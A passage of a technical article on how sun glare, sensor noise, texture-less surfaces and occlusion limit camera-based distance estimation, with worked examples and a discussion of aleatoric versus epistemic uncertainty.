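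The noise therefore depends on the sun as well as the sensor. The gain and dark noise are the same as on the test bench, and the noise formula still holds, but the light in the formula includes stray light. From a reading equivalent to 51,000 electrons, an engineer can correctly calculate that the noise is 226 electrons, but can't tell from the reading alone that 50,000 of the 51,000 came from stray light rather than the road.

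In the table, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio rises sevenfold as the car disappears, so judging a camera by it can mislead. *Measuring the impact of flare light on Dynamic Range* (Koren, 2018) reports the same effect in photographs of a chart of grey patches, each containing two smaller patches, one twice as bright as the other. Placing a large, bright light box behind the chart improved the ordinary ratio in the darker patches but worsened the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference between the small patches divided by the noise.

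Partial blockage does much less damage than stray light. A speck of dirt that blocks 30% of the light leaves 840 electrons from the car and 700 from the road, so the difference between them is still 5.3 times the noise.

### Measuring glare

Sensor makers advertise dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a sensor can measure. It is given in decibels, where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) lists 120 dB (a million to one) for its automotive sensor IMX828 when it compensates for flickering LED lamps, and 150 dB when it gives priority to dynamic range. But the bench tests behind such figures leave out the lens, which can take away most of the sensor's range. Koren reported that whole cameras often had much less dynamic range than their sensors, and that the best he had seen by 2018 had under 90 dB (about 32,000 to one).

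The dynamic range that remains under glare depends on the scene. Talvala and colleagues measured the glare spread functions of several cameras by turning them past a small white LED, then simulated other scenes. With only a point of light in view, a good single-lens reflex camera could record nearly 20 stops, or about a million to one, since each stop is a factor of two. With a bright area covering half the view, the same camera could record 9 stops, or about 500 to one, and a compact camera only 7. The cameras date from 2007 or earlier, but the dependence on the scene comes from the optics and applies to newer cameras too.

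Test standards have to fix the scene so that cameras can be compared. ISO's *Optics and Optical instruments* (1994) covers veiling glare from lenses, and the 2017 standard extends testing to the whole camera, including its image processing. The tester photographs a white chart with black areas that cover at most 5% of it. Any brightness the camera records in the black areas beyond what they reflect is stray light. In one version of the test, the result is the brightness of a black area as a percentage of the brightness of the white around it. ISO does not set a limit that cameras have to meet.

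Koren measured 0.187% stray light with a high-quality lens and 0.130% with a consumer zoom lens. With the first lens, white surroundings bright enough to release a million electrons per pixel would add about 1,900 stray electrons to a dark pixel, close to the second row of the table. The zoom lens scored better on this test, but faint patches on Koren's own chart were harder to see through it. Koren notes that the ISO figure ignores how stray light falls off with distance from its source. A single percentage from an evenly white chart is probably a poor guide for a car driving towards a low sun.

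IEEE's automotive standard comes closer to that situation. According to Imatest's *Stray Light (Flare) Documentation*, it contains two measures of flare. Flare intensity compares the stray light with the image of a matt surface that reflects evenly in all directions, and normalised flare compares it with the direct image of the light source. Image Engineering's *IEEE-2020 Standard Testing* says the standard also measures contrast signal-to-noise ratio, which avoids the problem in the table. The test company DXOMARK describes a procedure, which it says is now part of the standard, that measures flare at a series of light angles. The procedure lets the tester mount the windscreen on the bench with the camera. ISO's *Digital imaging — Image flare measurement — Part 2*, which also covers flare at different angles, is still a working draft.

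### What a better sensor or exposure can restore

HDR sensors prevent saturation. Some combine several exposures, which can leave ghost images of fast-moving objects, according to Electronic Design. Others store more charge in a single exposure. Laser Focus World's *Seeing is believing with today's CMOS image sensor technology* describes pixels in which a large capacitor collects the electrons that overflow from the photodiode, the part that converts light into charge. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* presents a sensor in which a photodiode holds 10,000 electrons and the capacitor holds another 210,000.

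A pixel with that capacity could hold the 51,000 electrons of the glare example, so the difference would be 0.9 times the noise instead of zero. It could also take an exposure four times as long without saturating, collecting about 204,000 electrons and raising the ratio to 1.8, but with more motion blur. It could not restore the original ratio of 6.3. McCann Imaging's *Camera Veiling Glare* states more generally that multiple exposures record the light on the sensor more finely but do not change the range of that light. *Performance investigation of cameras using HDR sensors for daylight glare evaluations* found the same limit in two HDR cameras under indoor glare. One camera measured brightness to within 10% under strong light, but the darker areas of its images became noisy when the glare was intense.

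Exposure control is a cheaper remedy for saturation. If the example camera shortens its exposure by a quarter, the road pixel collects about 38,000 electrons, which is below its limit. The difference between car and road is then 150 electrons, or 0.77 times the noise. Shortening the exposure further lowers this ratio, to 0.28 at a tenth of the original exposure, because the camera collects less light from the car as well as from the sun.

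### Keeping stray light out

Coatings and hoods act before the light reaches the sensor, so they can recover contrast that no later step can. If they cut the stray light in the example from 50,000 electrons to 5,000, the ratio rises from 0.9 to 2.6. Kotp and Torki report that an uncoated glass surface reflects about 4% of the light. A lens with 20 separate uncoated elements has 40 such surfaces, so only about 20% of the light would pass straight through. An anti-reflective coating is a thin layer that makes the reflections from its two faces cancel out, but it works best for particular wavelengths and angles, and it can wear off.

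*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) states that cost and size often lead manufacturers to use simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings in car cameras. A lens hood blocks light from outside the field of view, but it doesn't help when the sun is in the picture.

Talvala and colleagues put a perforated mask in front of the camera to reduce glare. In their example, the glare in a pixel is 15 times the true signal, which leaves an 8-bit sensor about 4 bits for the signal. A mask that blocks 90% of the light raises that to about 7 bits. But the camera must take at least ten pictures to capture the whole scene through the holes, so the method suits a still scene far better than a moving car.

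### What processing can recover

Software can subtract the stray light, but the noise remains. Removing exactly 50,000 electrons from both pixels in the example would leave 1,200 and 1,000 on average, each still with noise of about 226. The picture would look clearer to a person, but the outline would be no more certain. Software also has to estimate how much to subtract. ISO warns that subtracting the average flare from the whole image can remove too much from dark areas and lose detail in the shadows.

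A more careful method, deconvolution, uses the glare spread function to calculate how much stray light each bright pixel sent to every other pixel. It fails if the brightest pixels have saturated, because their true brightness is then unknown. Alam and colleagues first estimate the brightness of saturated areas, then apply deconvolution to linear data, before the camera compresses its tones. They report better results on tasks including object detection, depth estimation and lane detection. The brightness estimate may be good enough to calculate the glare elsewhere in the image, but it cannot reveal a cyclist inside the saturated area. Qian and colleagues use a generative model to add realistic glare to clean images, and train a separate network on the resulting pairs to remove it. That network is also limited by missing information, since it produces only one of the many clean images that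 could fit the same recording.

Using raw sensor data, which Tesla has called "direct photon counting", avoids losses from the camera's own processing. If a camera spreads a range of 210,000 electrons evenly over 8 bits, each grey level covers about 820 electrons, and rounding removes most of a 200-electron difference. Raw data with more bits preserve both the difference and the shot noise, so the ratio in the example stays at 0.9.

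Combining several pictures can work better than using one because it gathers more light. Koren found that merging several underexposed images in a Google Pixel phone's HDR mode improved the contrast signal-to-noise ratio by 7 to 10 dB, a factor of roughly two to three. Some of the gain came with visible blurring.

### Sun-glare data sets

Measurements on pictures of real roads are scarce. Yahiaoui, Uřičář and colleagues (2020) found no public data set when they developed a glare detector for cars' surround-view cameras in *Let The Sunshine in*, so they made their own. Esfahani (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, collected images from different cameras because the look of glare changes with the camera, shutter speed and exposure.

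For *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) recorded about 40 hours of driving around Orlando, Florida, of which just over 18 minutes showed sun glare and traffic signs together. They took 2,157 images from those minutes and tested several object detectors on them. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right signs and places tight boxes around them. Detectors trained on ordinary images averaged 19.4. Training on glare images raised the average to 39.6, and training on a mixture raised it to 42.3.

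Training cannot restore information that is missing from an image, so a large part of the initial loss must have been epistemic. Some of it may have had little to do with glare, since the glare images also trained the detectors on the cameras and roads in the test. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving data sets, notes that the glare in these pictures is mostly in the sky and seldom on the signs, and that only one sign per image is labeled. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors perform on objects directly in front of the sun, where saturation is most likely.

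Artificial glare could fill that gap, but only if it is realistic. *Reliable Perception under Veiling Glare* (Raihana, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) adds glare of adjustable size, shape, position and intensity to existing driving images. On measures such as contrast, the artificial glare agreed well with real glare of mild to moderate severity from the same data set. The paper did not show this agreement for severe glare, which harms distance estimates the most.

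## Texture-less surfaces and how constant noise becomes varying error

A vision system may be unable to tell how far away a blank white wall is, even in uniform daylight with no glare and nothing blocking the view. Many systems measure distance by finding the same point in two images, which is hard when every point on the wall looks like its neighbours. A brick wall of the same brightness produces the same pixel noise, but its distance is far easier to measure.

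### Finding the shift between two images

A stereo camera has two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in their images, and this shift, called the disparity, is larger for near objects than for distant ones. Software aligns the images so that each point lies in the same row of both, then searches along that row for matches.

In 1981, Lucas and Kanade, in *An Iterative Image Registration Technique with an Application to Stereo Vision*, showed how to calculate the shift from the brightness gradient (the change in brightness from one pixel to the next) instead of trying every possible shift. Suppose that *F*(*x*) is the brightness along a row of one image, and that the other image shows the same pattern shifted by *h* pixels, so *G*(*x*) = *F*(*x* + *h*). If the shift is small,

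*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*) ≈ *h* · *F*′(*x*)

where *F*′ is the gradient. If the brightness rises by 20 grey levels per pixel and *G* is 10 levels above *F*, the shift is about half a pixel.

Noise makes a single pixel unreliable, so the method uses a whole window of pixels and chooses the *h* that minimises the sum of (*F* + *hF*′ − *G*)². Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives

*h* = Σ *F*′(*G* − *F*) / Σ *F*′²

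where Σ stands for the sum over the window. The program then moves one image by this amount and repeats the calculation until the shift settles. As Lucas and Kanade point out, the division fails only if the gradient is zero everywhere in the window, and then the shift really is undefined.

### From pixel noise to matching error

Now suppose that the difference *G* − *F* also contains random noise *n*, which is independent from pixel to pixel and has the same standard deviation σ_n everywhere. Replacing *G* − *F* with *hF*′ + *n* in the formula gives the true shift plus an error of Σ *F*′*n* / Σ *F*′². This error is zero on average. The variance of Σ *F*′*n* is σ_n² Σ *F*′², and dividing by the square of Σ *F*′² leaves

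σ_h² = σ_n² / Σ *F*′²

The noise σ_n is the same for every image, but the sum of squared gradients depends on the scene, so homoscedastic noise in the pixels produces heteroscedastic error in the match.

For example, suppose the window is 15 by 15 pixels and the difference image has a noise of 2 grey levels. On a surface with a gradient of 20 grey levels per pixel, the sum of squared gradients is 225 × 400 = 90,000, and the standard error of the shift is 2/300, or about 0.007 pixels. With a gradient of 0.5, the sum is 56 and the error is about 0.27 pixels, forty times as large.

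The same formula applies to veiling glare. The heaviest stray light in the earlier example raised the noise about sevenfold without changing the difference between car and road, so the matching error would also grow about sevenfold. The gradient is zero in a saturated patch, as it is on a perfectly blank wall.

### The aperture problem

Software can also match successive frames from one moving camera. The resulting map of movements is called optical flow, and here a point can move both sideways and vertically. If *p* and *q* are the horizontal and vertical gradients, *r* is the change in brightness between the frames, and (*u*, *v*) is the movement, then a point that keeps its brightness satisfies

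*pu* + *qv* + *r* = 0

This is one equation with two unknowns. Using a window of pixels usually solves this, but not if the window contains only a straight edge. Sliding an edge along its own direction changes nothing inside the window, so only movement across the edge is visible, which is called the aperture problem.

The covariance matrix of (*u*, *v*), which describes the error in every direction, shows the same thing. It is σ_n² times the inverse of a matrix *M* of summed gradient products, with Σ *p*² and Σ *q*² on the diagonal and Σ *pq* off it. If the window above has a gradient of 20 across an edge and an uncorrelated gradient of 0.5 along it, the error in the movement is 0.007 pixels across the edge and 0.27 pixels along it. For a perfect edge, *M* has no inverse and the error along the edge is unlimited. At corners, the movement is well determined in both directions. In a test in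 *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) with 30 corners in an artificial scene, the average estimate was (0.612, 0.393) pixels for a true movement of (0.6, 0.4).

The aperture problem affects stereo cameras too. The shift between the two images is horizontal, so a long horizontal guard rail provides almost no information about distance, however sharply it stands out from the background.

Tirado-Garín, Warburg and Civera (2023), in *DAC*, derived the same matrix from a more general starting point. Assuming independent Gaussian noise, they found that the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a position, equals *M* divided by the noise variance. Its inverse is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so better software cannot reduce the variance below this limit without extra assumptions about the scene. They applied the result to four neural networks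 that detect distinctive image points, using the networks' score maps in place of brightness. Points with larger calculated uncertainty tended to give less accurate matches.

### From disparity to distance

For a stereo camera with focal length *f* in pixels and a distance *B* between its lenses (the baseline), an object with disparity *d* is at a distance *z* = *fB*/*d*. Differentiating this turns an error in disparity into an error in distance:

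σ_z = *z*² σ_d / (*fB*)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 m, the two surfaces from the example give the following errors.

| Distance | Disparity (pixels) | Distance error, gradient 20 | Distance error, gradient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30 | 0.002 m | 0.09 m |
| 50 m | 6 | 0.06 m | 2.2 m |
| 200 m | 1.5 | 0.9 m | 36 m |

Distance therefore adds a second source of heteroscedasticity. Even if the disparity error were constant, the distance error would grow with the square of the distance. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this makes motorways especially demanding, because a car there has to measure the distance to vehicles more than 200 m away. According to *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026), the error is also larger for objects off to one side, because the baseline looks shorter from there.

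At long range, the errors also become lopsided. For an object 200 m away, a disparity 0.27 pixels too small gives a distance of 243 m, while one 0.27 pixels too large gives 170 m.

Engineers often treat the disparity error as constant. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) puts it at about 0.1 pixels for cameras that do not project a pattern onto the scene. For the example camera, that would mean a depth error of 0.8 m at 50 m, whatever the surface. But according to *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026), depth uncertainty is usually measured by photographing a flat, highly textured target. This is a favourable case, and the error could be much larger for the back of a plain white lorry.

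### Where the derivation fails

The formula assumes the gradient is known, but software has to estimate it from noisy pixels. Noise of 2 grey levels in the difference image corresponds to about 1.4 in each image. If the software takes half the difference between a pixel's two neighbours as the gradient, that estimate has noise of 1 grey level per pixel. On the surface with a true gradient of 0.5, the noise then contributes four times as much to the sum of squares as the surface does, and the calculated error is 0.12 pixels instead of 0.27. On a blank wall, the calculated error is 0.13 pixels, even though the images contain no information about the shift.

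Small differences between the cameras also matter more on a plain surface. If one image is a single grey level brighter than the other, the estimated shift is off by 0.05 pixels where the gradient is a constant 20 grey levels per pixel, and by 2 pixels where it is 0.5. At a distance of 50 m, a 2-pixel error is a depth error of about 17 m. Lucas and Kanade extended their method to estimate brightness differences as well, but a brightness difference is indistinguishable from a shift if the gradient is the same throughout the window.

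Repeated patterns cause a different failure. Suppose a fence 10 m away has identical pickets 0.15 m apart, which is 15 pixels in the image. The correct disparity is 30 pixels, but 15 and 45 fit almost as well, and they correspond to distances of 20 m and 6.7 m. The edges of the pickets have steep gradients, so the formula gives an error of around 0.01 pixels even when the match is wrong by a whole picket. A single Gaussian cannot describe the errors because they form separate clusters, much like those for the pedestrian who may be behind the van.

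### Measured errors in optical flow

In *A Heteroscedastic Likelihood Model for Two-frame Optical Flow*, Farnworth, Renton and colleagues (2020) measured how matching errors depend on texture. They tested the Lucas–Kanade method and Gunnar Farnebäck's method, which estimates the movement of every pixel, in a simulated environment where the true movement is known. At each point they used the matrix *M* to split the error into a part along the strongest gradient and a part at right angles to it, then grouped each part by the gradient's strength in its direction. This gave 742 million error values for the Farnebäck method. The errors shrank almost steadily as texture increased, as the derivation predicts.

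The matching errors were far from Gaussian, with a sharp peak and very wide tails. Farnworth and colleagues fitted a mixture of a Laplace distribution, which has a pointed peak, and a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. Errors in a real image cannot exceed the image's width, so their variance is finite, but if the tails are this heavy, it depends mostly on a few huge errors. A standard error is then a poor guide to both typical matches and the worst ones.

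They used the fitted model to estimate a camera's path through the simulation and compared it with a standard method that assumes Gaussian noise of constant size. Drift is the error in the final position as a percentage of the distance travelled.

| Matching method and path | Drift with constant Gaussian noise | Drift with texture-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| Farnebäck, straight | 1.41% | 0.71% |
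| Farnebäck, figure of eight | 4.16% | 0.67% |
| Lucas–Kanade, straight | 0.72% | 0.50% |
| Lucas–Kanade, figure of eight | 1.51% | 1.01% |

The new model changes both the shape of the error distribution and its dependence on texture, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. The researchers had to discard points with very little texture when using the Farnebäck method, because many of them wrongly showed no movement and biased the result. They acknowledge that the model assigns too little uncertainty to matches on regular grids, where texture is strong but the match may be wrong.

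### Flat minima and false matches in stereo

Many stereo programs calculate a matching cost for every possible disparity and choose the lowest. On a well-textured surface, the cost has one narrow minimum. On a blank surface, the minimum is wide and flat, so a range of disparities fits about equally well. In *Mixed Probability Models for Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Zhong and Mehltretter therefore trained a network to model the error with a uniform distribution in texture-less and occluded areas and a Laplace distribution elsewhere. They counted an area as texture-less if its mean squared horizontal gradient was below 4, which corresponds to a gradient of 2 grey levels per pixel.

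Training used 20 image pairs from KITTI, a widely used collection of recordings from a car, and testing used 100 others. With a simple matching method, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error in the difficult areas was 0.80, against 0.72 for a model that used a Laplace distribution everywhere. With a learned matching method the gain was smaller, from 0.70 to 0.73. The Laplace model often predicted low uncertainty where errors were large, for instance on a bare wall. But the two models ranked pixels by reliability about equally well, so the benefit was mainly in predicting the size of the errors.

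Such predictions may not carry over to new surroundings. In *Joint Estimation of Depth and Its Uncertainty from Stereo Images* (2022), Mehltretter trained networks on artificial scenes and then on indoor photographs. Some versions estimated only aleatoric uncertainty, some only epistemic, and some both. Aleatoric uncertainty includes the effect of missing texture. The table gives the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error.

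| Test images | Aleatoric only | Epistemic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, same collection as training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Indoor, different collection | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Streets (KITTI) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

A blank wall is as hard to match in a street as in a living room, but the network's learned estimate of that difficulty became much less useful outdoors. The combined uncertainty estimate still picked out many of the worst pixels, and discarding the most uncertain 10% cut the mean error by more than half on all three sets.

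False matches remain a problem for recent methods. Many modern matching networks first choose a coarse cell in the second image and then refine the position within a small window around it. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence*, showed that an uncertainty estimate based only on the refinement step cannot predict errors above about 10 pixels, because it is calculated as if the coarse cell were correct. They added a second, wider error distribution for wrong cells, weighted by how ambiguous the coarse match was. The addition has only nine parameters, which they fitted on 200 image pairs. The average gap between predicted and actual error fell from 7.8 to 1.6 pixels, and the rank correlation between them rose from 0.24 to 0.36. The new estimate is clearly better, but it is still a weak guide to the error of any single match.

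Hoang and colleagues also used the new estimates to give doubtful matches less weight when aligning two views of a flat scene. This raised the accuracy of one matching network from 52.6 to 60.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of that gain did not require an uncertainty estimate from the network, since giving less weight to matches that disagreed with the initial fit raised the score to 59.4. Starting from a more robust fitting method gave 60.2, and the new weights then added only 0.8.

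### Networks that use context

A person can easily judge the distance to a blank wall because its edges are visible and walls are usually flat. Networks can learn to do the same. If the edges of a wall 50 m away are accurate to 0.007 pixels, filling in a flat surface between them reduces the error in the middle from 2.2 m to around 6 cm. But this only works if the wall is actually flat. If it bulges by half a metre, the estimate is wrong by half a metre, and the bulge may not be visible in the images.

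Recent results suggest that such networks handle the interior of plain surfaces well. *CogStereo* (2025) still describes texture-less surfaces as a common cause of failure for networks that rely on matching alone, but newer models also use cues from a single image, such as perspective and the familiar sizes of objects. *Generalization Evaluation of Deep Stereo Matching Methods for UAV-Based Forestry Applications* (2025) reports that one of these models, BridgeDepth, had an error rate of 0.39% on ETH3D, the data set it uses to judge performance in low-texture areas. In occluded areas of KITTI street scenes, BridgeDepth's error rate was 22.5%.

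The remaining errors tend to lie at the borders of plain surfaces. *MLG-Stereo* (2026) reports that the errors in its five worst results on the Middlebury benchmark of indoor scenes were mainly in occluded areas with fine structures, such as railings, and at edges next to weak texture. For a car, the edge of a plain lorry matters more than its middle, because the edge determines whether there is room to pass.

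*Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (Tang, Damaraju and Zickler, 2026) tested this with artificial scenes containing only regular polygons with up to eight sides. A model that had learned these few shapes could complete a border even where an object blended into its background. After four recent stereo models were trained on such scenes, their disparity errors averaged 0.12 to 0.15 pixels over the whole image, but 0.8 to 0.9 pixels within two pixels of a border. FoundationStereo, a large model designed to work on new kinds of images without further training, was wrong by more than two pixels on 29% of the image. Flat polygons are unlike most real scenes, so we can't infer much from that figure about its performance on streets. The border errors of the retrained models are stronger evidence, since those models had seen many examples of exactly these shapes.

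Tang and colleagues also built a model that generates several possible depth maps for the same pair of images. Its border error was slightly lower, at 0.74 pixels. When they constructed scenes with two equally valid interpretations, different samples showed one or the other instead of an impossible average, so a user can see that the images fit both.

Context cannot help if a blank wall fills both images. A wall at 5 m may then produce the same pair of images as a wall at 10 m, so a network can only return a distance that was common in its training data.

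## Whether a better camera, a new viewpoint or more training data removes the uncertainty

Moving the camera to one side can reveal whether a pedestrian is standing behind a van, and a lens hood can reveal a car hidden by glare. Yet researchers often call this kind of uncertainty irreducible. Kendall and Gal class both constant and input-dependent noise as aleatoric uncertainty, and write that collecting more data cannot reduce it. Whether they are right depends on whether "more data" means only more training images or also new or better images of the same scene.

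### The argument that noise is irreducible

With the same camera under the same conditions, noise, glare and occlusion leave several answers open, and more training images do not reveal which one is correct in a given case, as the earlier glare example shows. This does not make the uncertainty irreducible, because an engineer can also change the camera or the viewpoint.

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) write in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* that aleatoric uncertainty would disappear if one could observe all the explanatory variables with increasing precision. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, list practical ways to reduce it, including a less noisy sensor, a second type of sensor and more careful annotators.

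The law of total variance shows how much an extra measurement *w* can achieve:

σ²(*x*) = E[Var(*y* | *x*, *w*) | *x*] + Var(E[*y* | *x*, *w*] | *x*)

The first term is the average variance left after the measurement, and the second is the variance the measurement removes. Since the second term can't be negative, a measurement never increases the variance on average. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who may be behind a van, the distance to the nearest road user had a variance of about 76 m², or a standard deviation of 8.7 m. A clear view behind the van would leave only ordinary measurement error, which has a variance of 0.25 m², or a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

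A partial view can still increase the variance in a particular case. If a glimpse of what may be a shoe raises the chance of a pedestrian from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, the standard deviation rises to 20 m. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the property market. A small flat listed at $10 million will almost certainly not sell, but learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue makes the outcome less certain.

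Extra sensors also have drawbacks. Heiss and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to rise in most cases when a model receives more inputs, because it has to learn how to use them. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) classifies one case of uncertainty as only partially reducible because an obstruction could block all the redundant sensors at once.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible only in practice from uncertainty built into the laws of physics. A die roll, for example, is predictable in principle, given enough detail about the throw. Glare and occlusion are similar, since the missing information exists somewhere in the scene. Shot noise is harder to avoid because it is closer to the kind built into physics, although collecting more light reduces it relative to the signal.

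More training images can also help if part of the error comes from too little training on similar images. Suppose a network has never been trained on glare, and its expected squared error in glare frames is 9 m², of which 4 m² is variance due to information missing from the image. Training on enough glare images could reduce the typical error from 3 m to 2 m, but no further. The network's predicted aleatoric variance would be a poor guide to how much the error could fall, because it barely rises on unfamiliar images.

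### Is a blank wall aleatoric or epistemic?

Researchers disagree about how to classify missing texture. Kendall and Gal give a featureless wall as an example of high aleatoric uncertainty. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, list the depth of textureless objects as an example of epistemic uncertainty in a stereo program.

The two papers concern different systems. Kendall and Gal train a network to estimate depth from a single image. If a blank wall fills the image, even a perfect network's estimate of the wall's distance would be uncertain, and training on more pictures of walls would not help. Their classification assumes that the network can learn to use all the information in the image.

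Rabiee and Biswas count uncertainty in stereo software as epistemic if it arises where the software's built-in assumptions fail, such as the assumption that points in one image have recognisable matches in the other. For a system that learns from data, they count uncertainty as epistemic if it arises because the image is unlike the training examples. By that test, a network that had seen thousands of blank walls would have little epistemic uncertainty about another one. They class a learned system's uncertainty about the depth of a shadowed area as aleatoric. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of system.

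Running a different program on the same images can show how much of the uncertainty comes from the software. For the earlier wall 50 m away, filling in a flat surface between the edges, instead of matching each patch separately, cut the error from 2.2 m to about 6 cm. If the wall is flat, nearly all of the 2.2 m was due to the matching method. When the wall fills both images, the program has no edges to use, and the uncertainty can be called aleatoric.

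A network's reported uncertainty may not show whether a better camera, a new viewpoint or more training data would help. Heiss and colleagues note that an ensemble of overly simple models typically counts the error from that simplicity as aleatoric, although they expect this problem to disappear with sufficiently flexible models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that many methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty neglect model bias, the systematic error in a model's predictions. An engineer who takes "aleatoric" to mean that the image lacks information might buy a new camera when better software would have been enough.

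### "Homoscedastic" as a weight for a task

In multi-task learning, "homoscedastic uncertainty" means a constant for each task, and this constant includes errors from every cause. Kendall and colleagues trained a single network to label the class of each pixel, separate individual objects and estimate depth. Such training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, and the result depends strongly on the weights. For two tasks with mean squared errors *L*₁ and *L*₂, they minimise

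*L*₁/(2σ₁²) + *L*₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁σ₂

The constants σ₁ and σ₂ are the same for every image, and the network learns them during training. A large σ gives a task less weight, while the last term stops σ from growing without limit. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, notes that this automatically reduces the weight of tasks with noisy labels. When Kendall and colleagues combined depth prediction with pixel classification, the learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best weights they had set by hand.

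Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives σ₁² = *L*₁. The constant σ₁ therefore settles at the root-mean-square error on the training data, whatever causes that error. If 5% of the example camera's training frames had glare, σ for distance would be about 0.49 m, too large for clear frames and far too small for frames with glare. This value would shrink as the network improved, and would be 49 if the network worked in centimetres. The constant is useful for balancing tasks but does not measure a constant noise in the camera.

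### Why two categories may be too few

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use both words for too many things. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, a model's uncertainty averaged over plausible settings of its parameters, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training. These can differ greatly. If the example camera's training frames were all clear and its test frames all had glare, the test data would have a hundred times the variance of the training data.

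One proposal is to start from a decision and the loss from a wrong answer. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, which is the variance if the loss is squared error. The reducible part is the expected fall in this uncertainty as the amount of new data grows without limit. This part depends on the loss, the learning method and the rule for collecting data.

The network starts with a squared error of 9 m² in glare, and collecting more glare frames with the same camera can remove 5 m² of it. If adding a radar with an independent error of 0.5 m is also allowed, about 8.8 m² is reducible. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data instead, since nobody has unlimited data.

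Young proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual way of measuring it. Under the definition, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data removes, while the measure is how much uncertainty would fall if someone revealed the unknown facts behind the data.

A coin example illustrates the proof. One coin has already landed but is covered, and a model trains on tosses of other coins, which carry no information about the covered one. Under the measure, all of the model's uncertainty about the covered coin is epistemic, because someone who had seen that coin would have no doubt, but under the definition none of it is, because no number of further tosses would help. Looking at the covered coin would remove the uncertainty.

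Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that requires data from a different source. For example, a fleet of cars that records only in summer will not collect images of snow-covered lane markings, however many summers it drives. The problem is almost as bad when the relevant images are rare. If one frame in 100,000 shows a condition, a set of 10,000 frames has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

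Disagreement between networks in an ensemble may not reveal such a gap. Young designed a simulation in which training could not supply the missing fact. True epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.37 nats (a unit of information), but disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.23 to 0.00035 nats during training because they all learned the same cautious answer. In Mehltretter's stereo tests, by contrast, epistemic estimates remained useful on unfamiliar streets.

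A natural defence is that "irreducible" only ever meant irreducible for a fixed way of collecting data. Gala's slides include this condition. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), writers originally held that expert knowledge, additional variables and better models could all reduce epistemic uncertainty, and machine-learning researchers later narrowed the list to more training data. Young replies that this defence concedes the point, since reducibility then depends on how one collects data, and that many tools still follow the literal definition, for example by requesting more data of the same kind when epistemic uncertainty is high.

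The defence makes the terminology consistent, but it also means that an engineer cannot tell from the word "aleatoric" whether a new sensor or viewpoint would help.

### A robot that takes a second look

In *Co-GLANCE*, Podolinsky, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built a system that acts on uncertainty without having to classify it. The system pairs a drone with a four-legged ground robot. A small network on the drone marks hidden areas large enough to conceal a person and assigns a robot to inspect each one. If the drone's detection of a person is uncertain, the system sends the ground robot for a closer look.

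The detector counts as unsure when its confidence is below a threshold. The researchers used labelled examples to set the threshold so that they could be 90% sure that at most 20% of the detections above it were wrong. In their test, 36% of all detections were wrong, compared with 20% of those above the threshold, but half of the detections fell below it and needed a second look. The test had only 30 examples, so one more mistake among the roughly 15 accepted detections would have raised their error rate by almost 7 percentage points. These figures also don't show how often the second look resolved the uncertainty.

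Podolinsky and colleagues partly attribute the large number of uncertain detections to their off-the-shelf detector, which had not been trained on aerial images. Some of the uncertainty was therefore epistemic, and training on such images should reduce it. A closer view from the ground can help whether the uncertainty comes from an unfamiliar angle or a bush blocking the view.

The new viewpoint also has to be suitable. For the training data, a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, assessed 8,190 hidden areas. It classified 55% as inspectable by either robot, 32% as needing the ground robot and 13% as needing both. By these labels, moving the drone alone would not have been enough for 45% of the areas. The labels are approximate, since the model chose the right robot for 85% of the areas in a smaller set labelled by people.

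A system must detect that an area is hidden before it can take a second look at it. In two field trials, Co-GLANCE scored 7.5 out of 12 for finding hidden areas, compared with 6 for a much slower system that ran a vision-language model in the cloud. A car can't send a robot ahead, but it can slow down until its own movement brings the hidden area into view.

### Remedies for each condition

The entries below follow mostly from how each condition arises, so they indicate whether a remedy can help but not by how much.

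| Condition | Better camera | New viewpoint | Second type of sensor | More training images of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read noise | Quieter circuits or a longer exposure reduce its effect | Moving closer spreads the object over more pixels | Helps if its errors are independent | Help the network use dim images, within the limit set by the noise |
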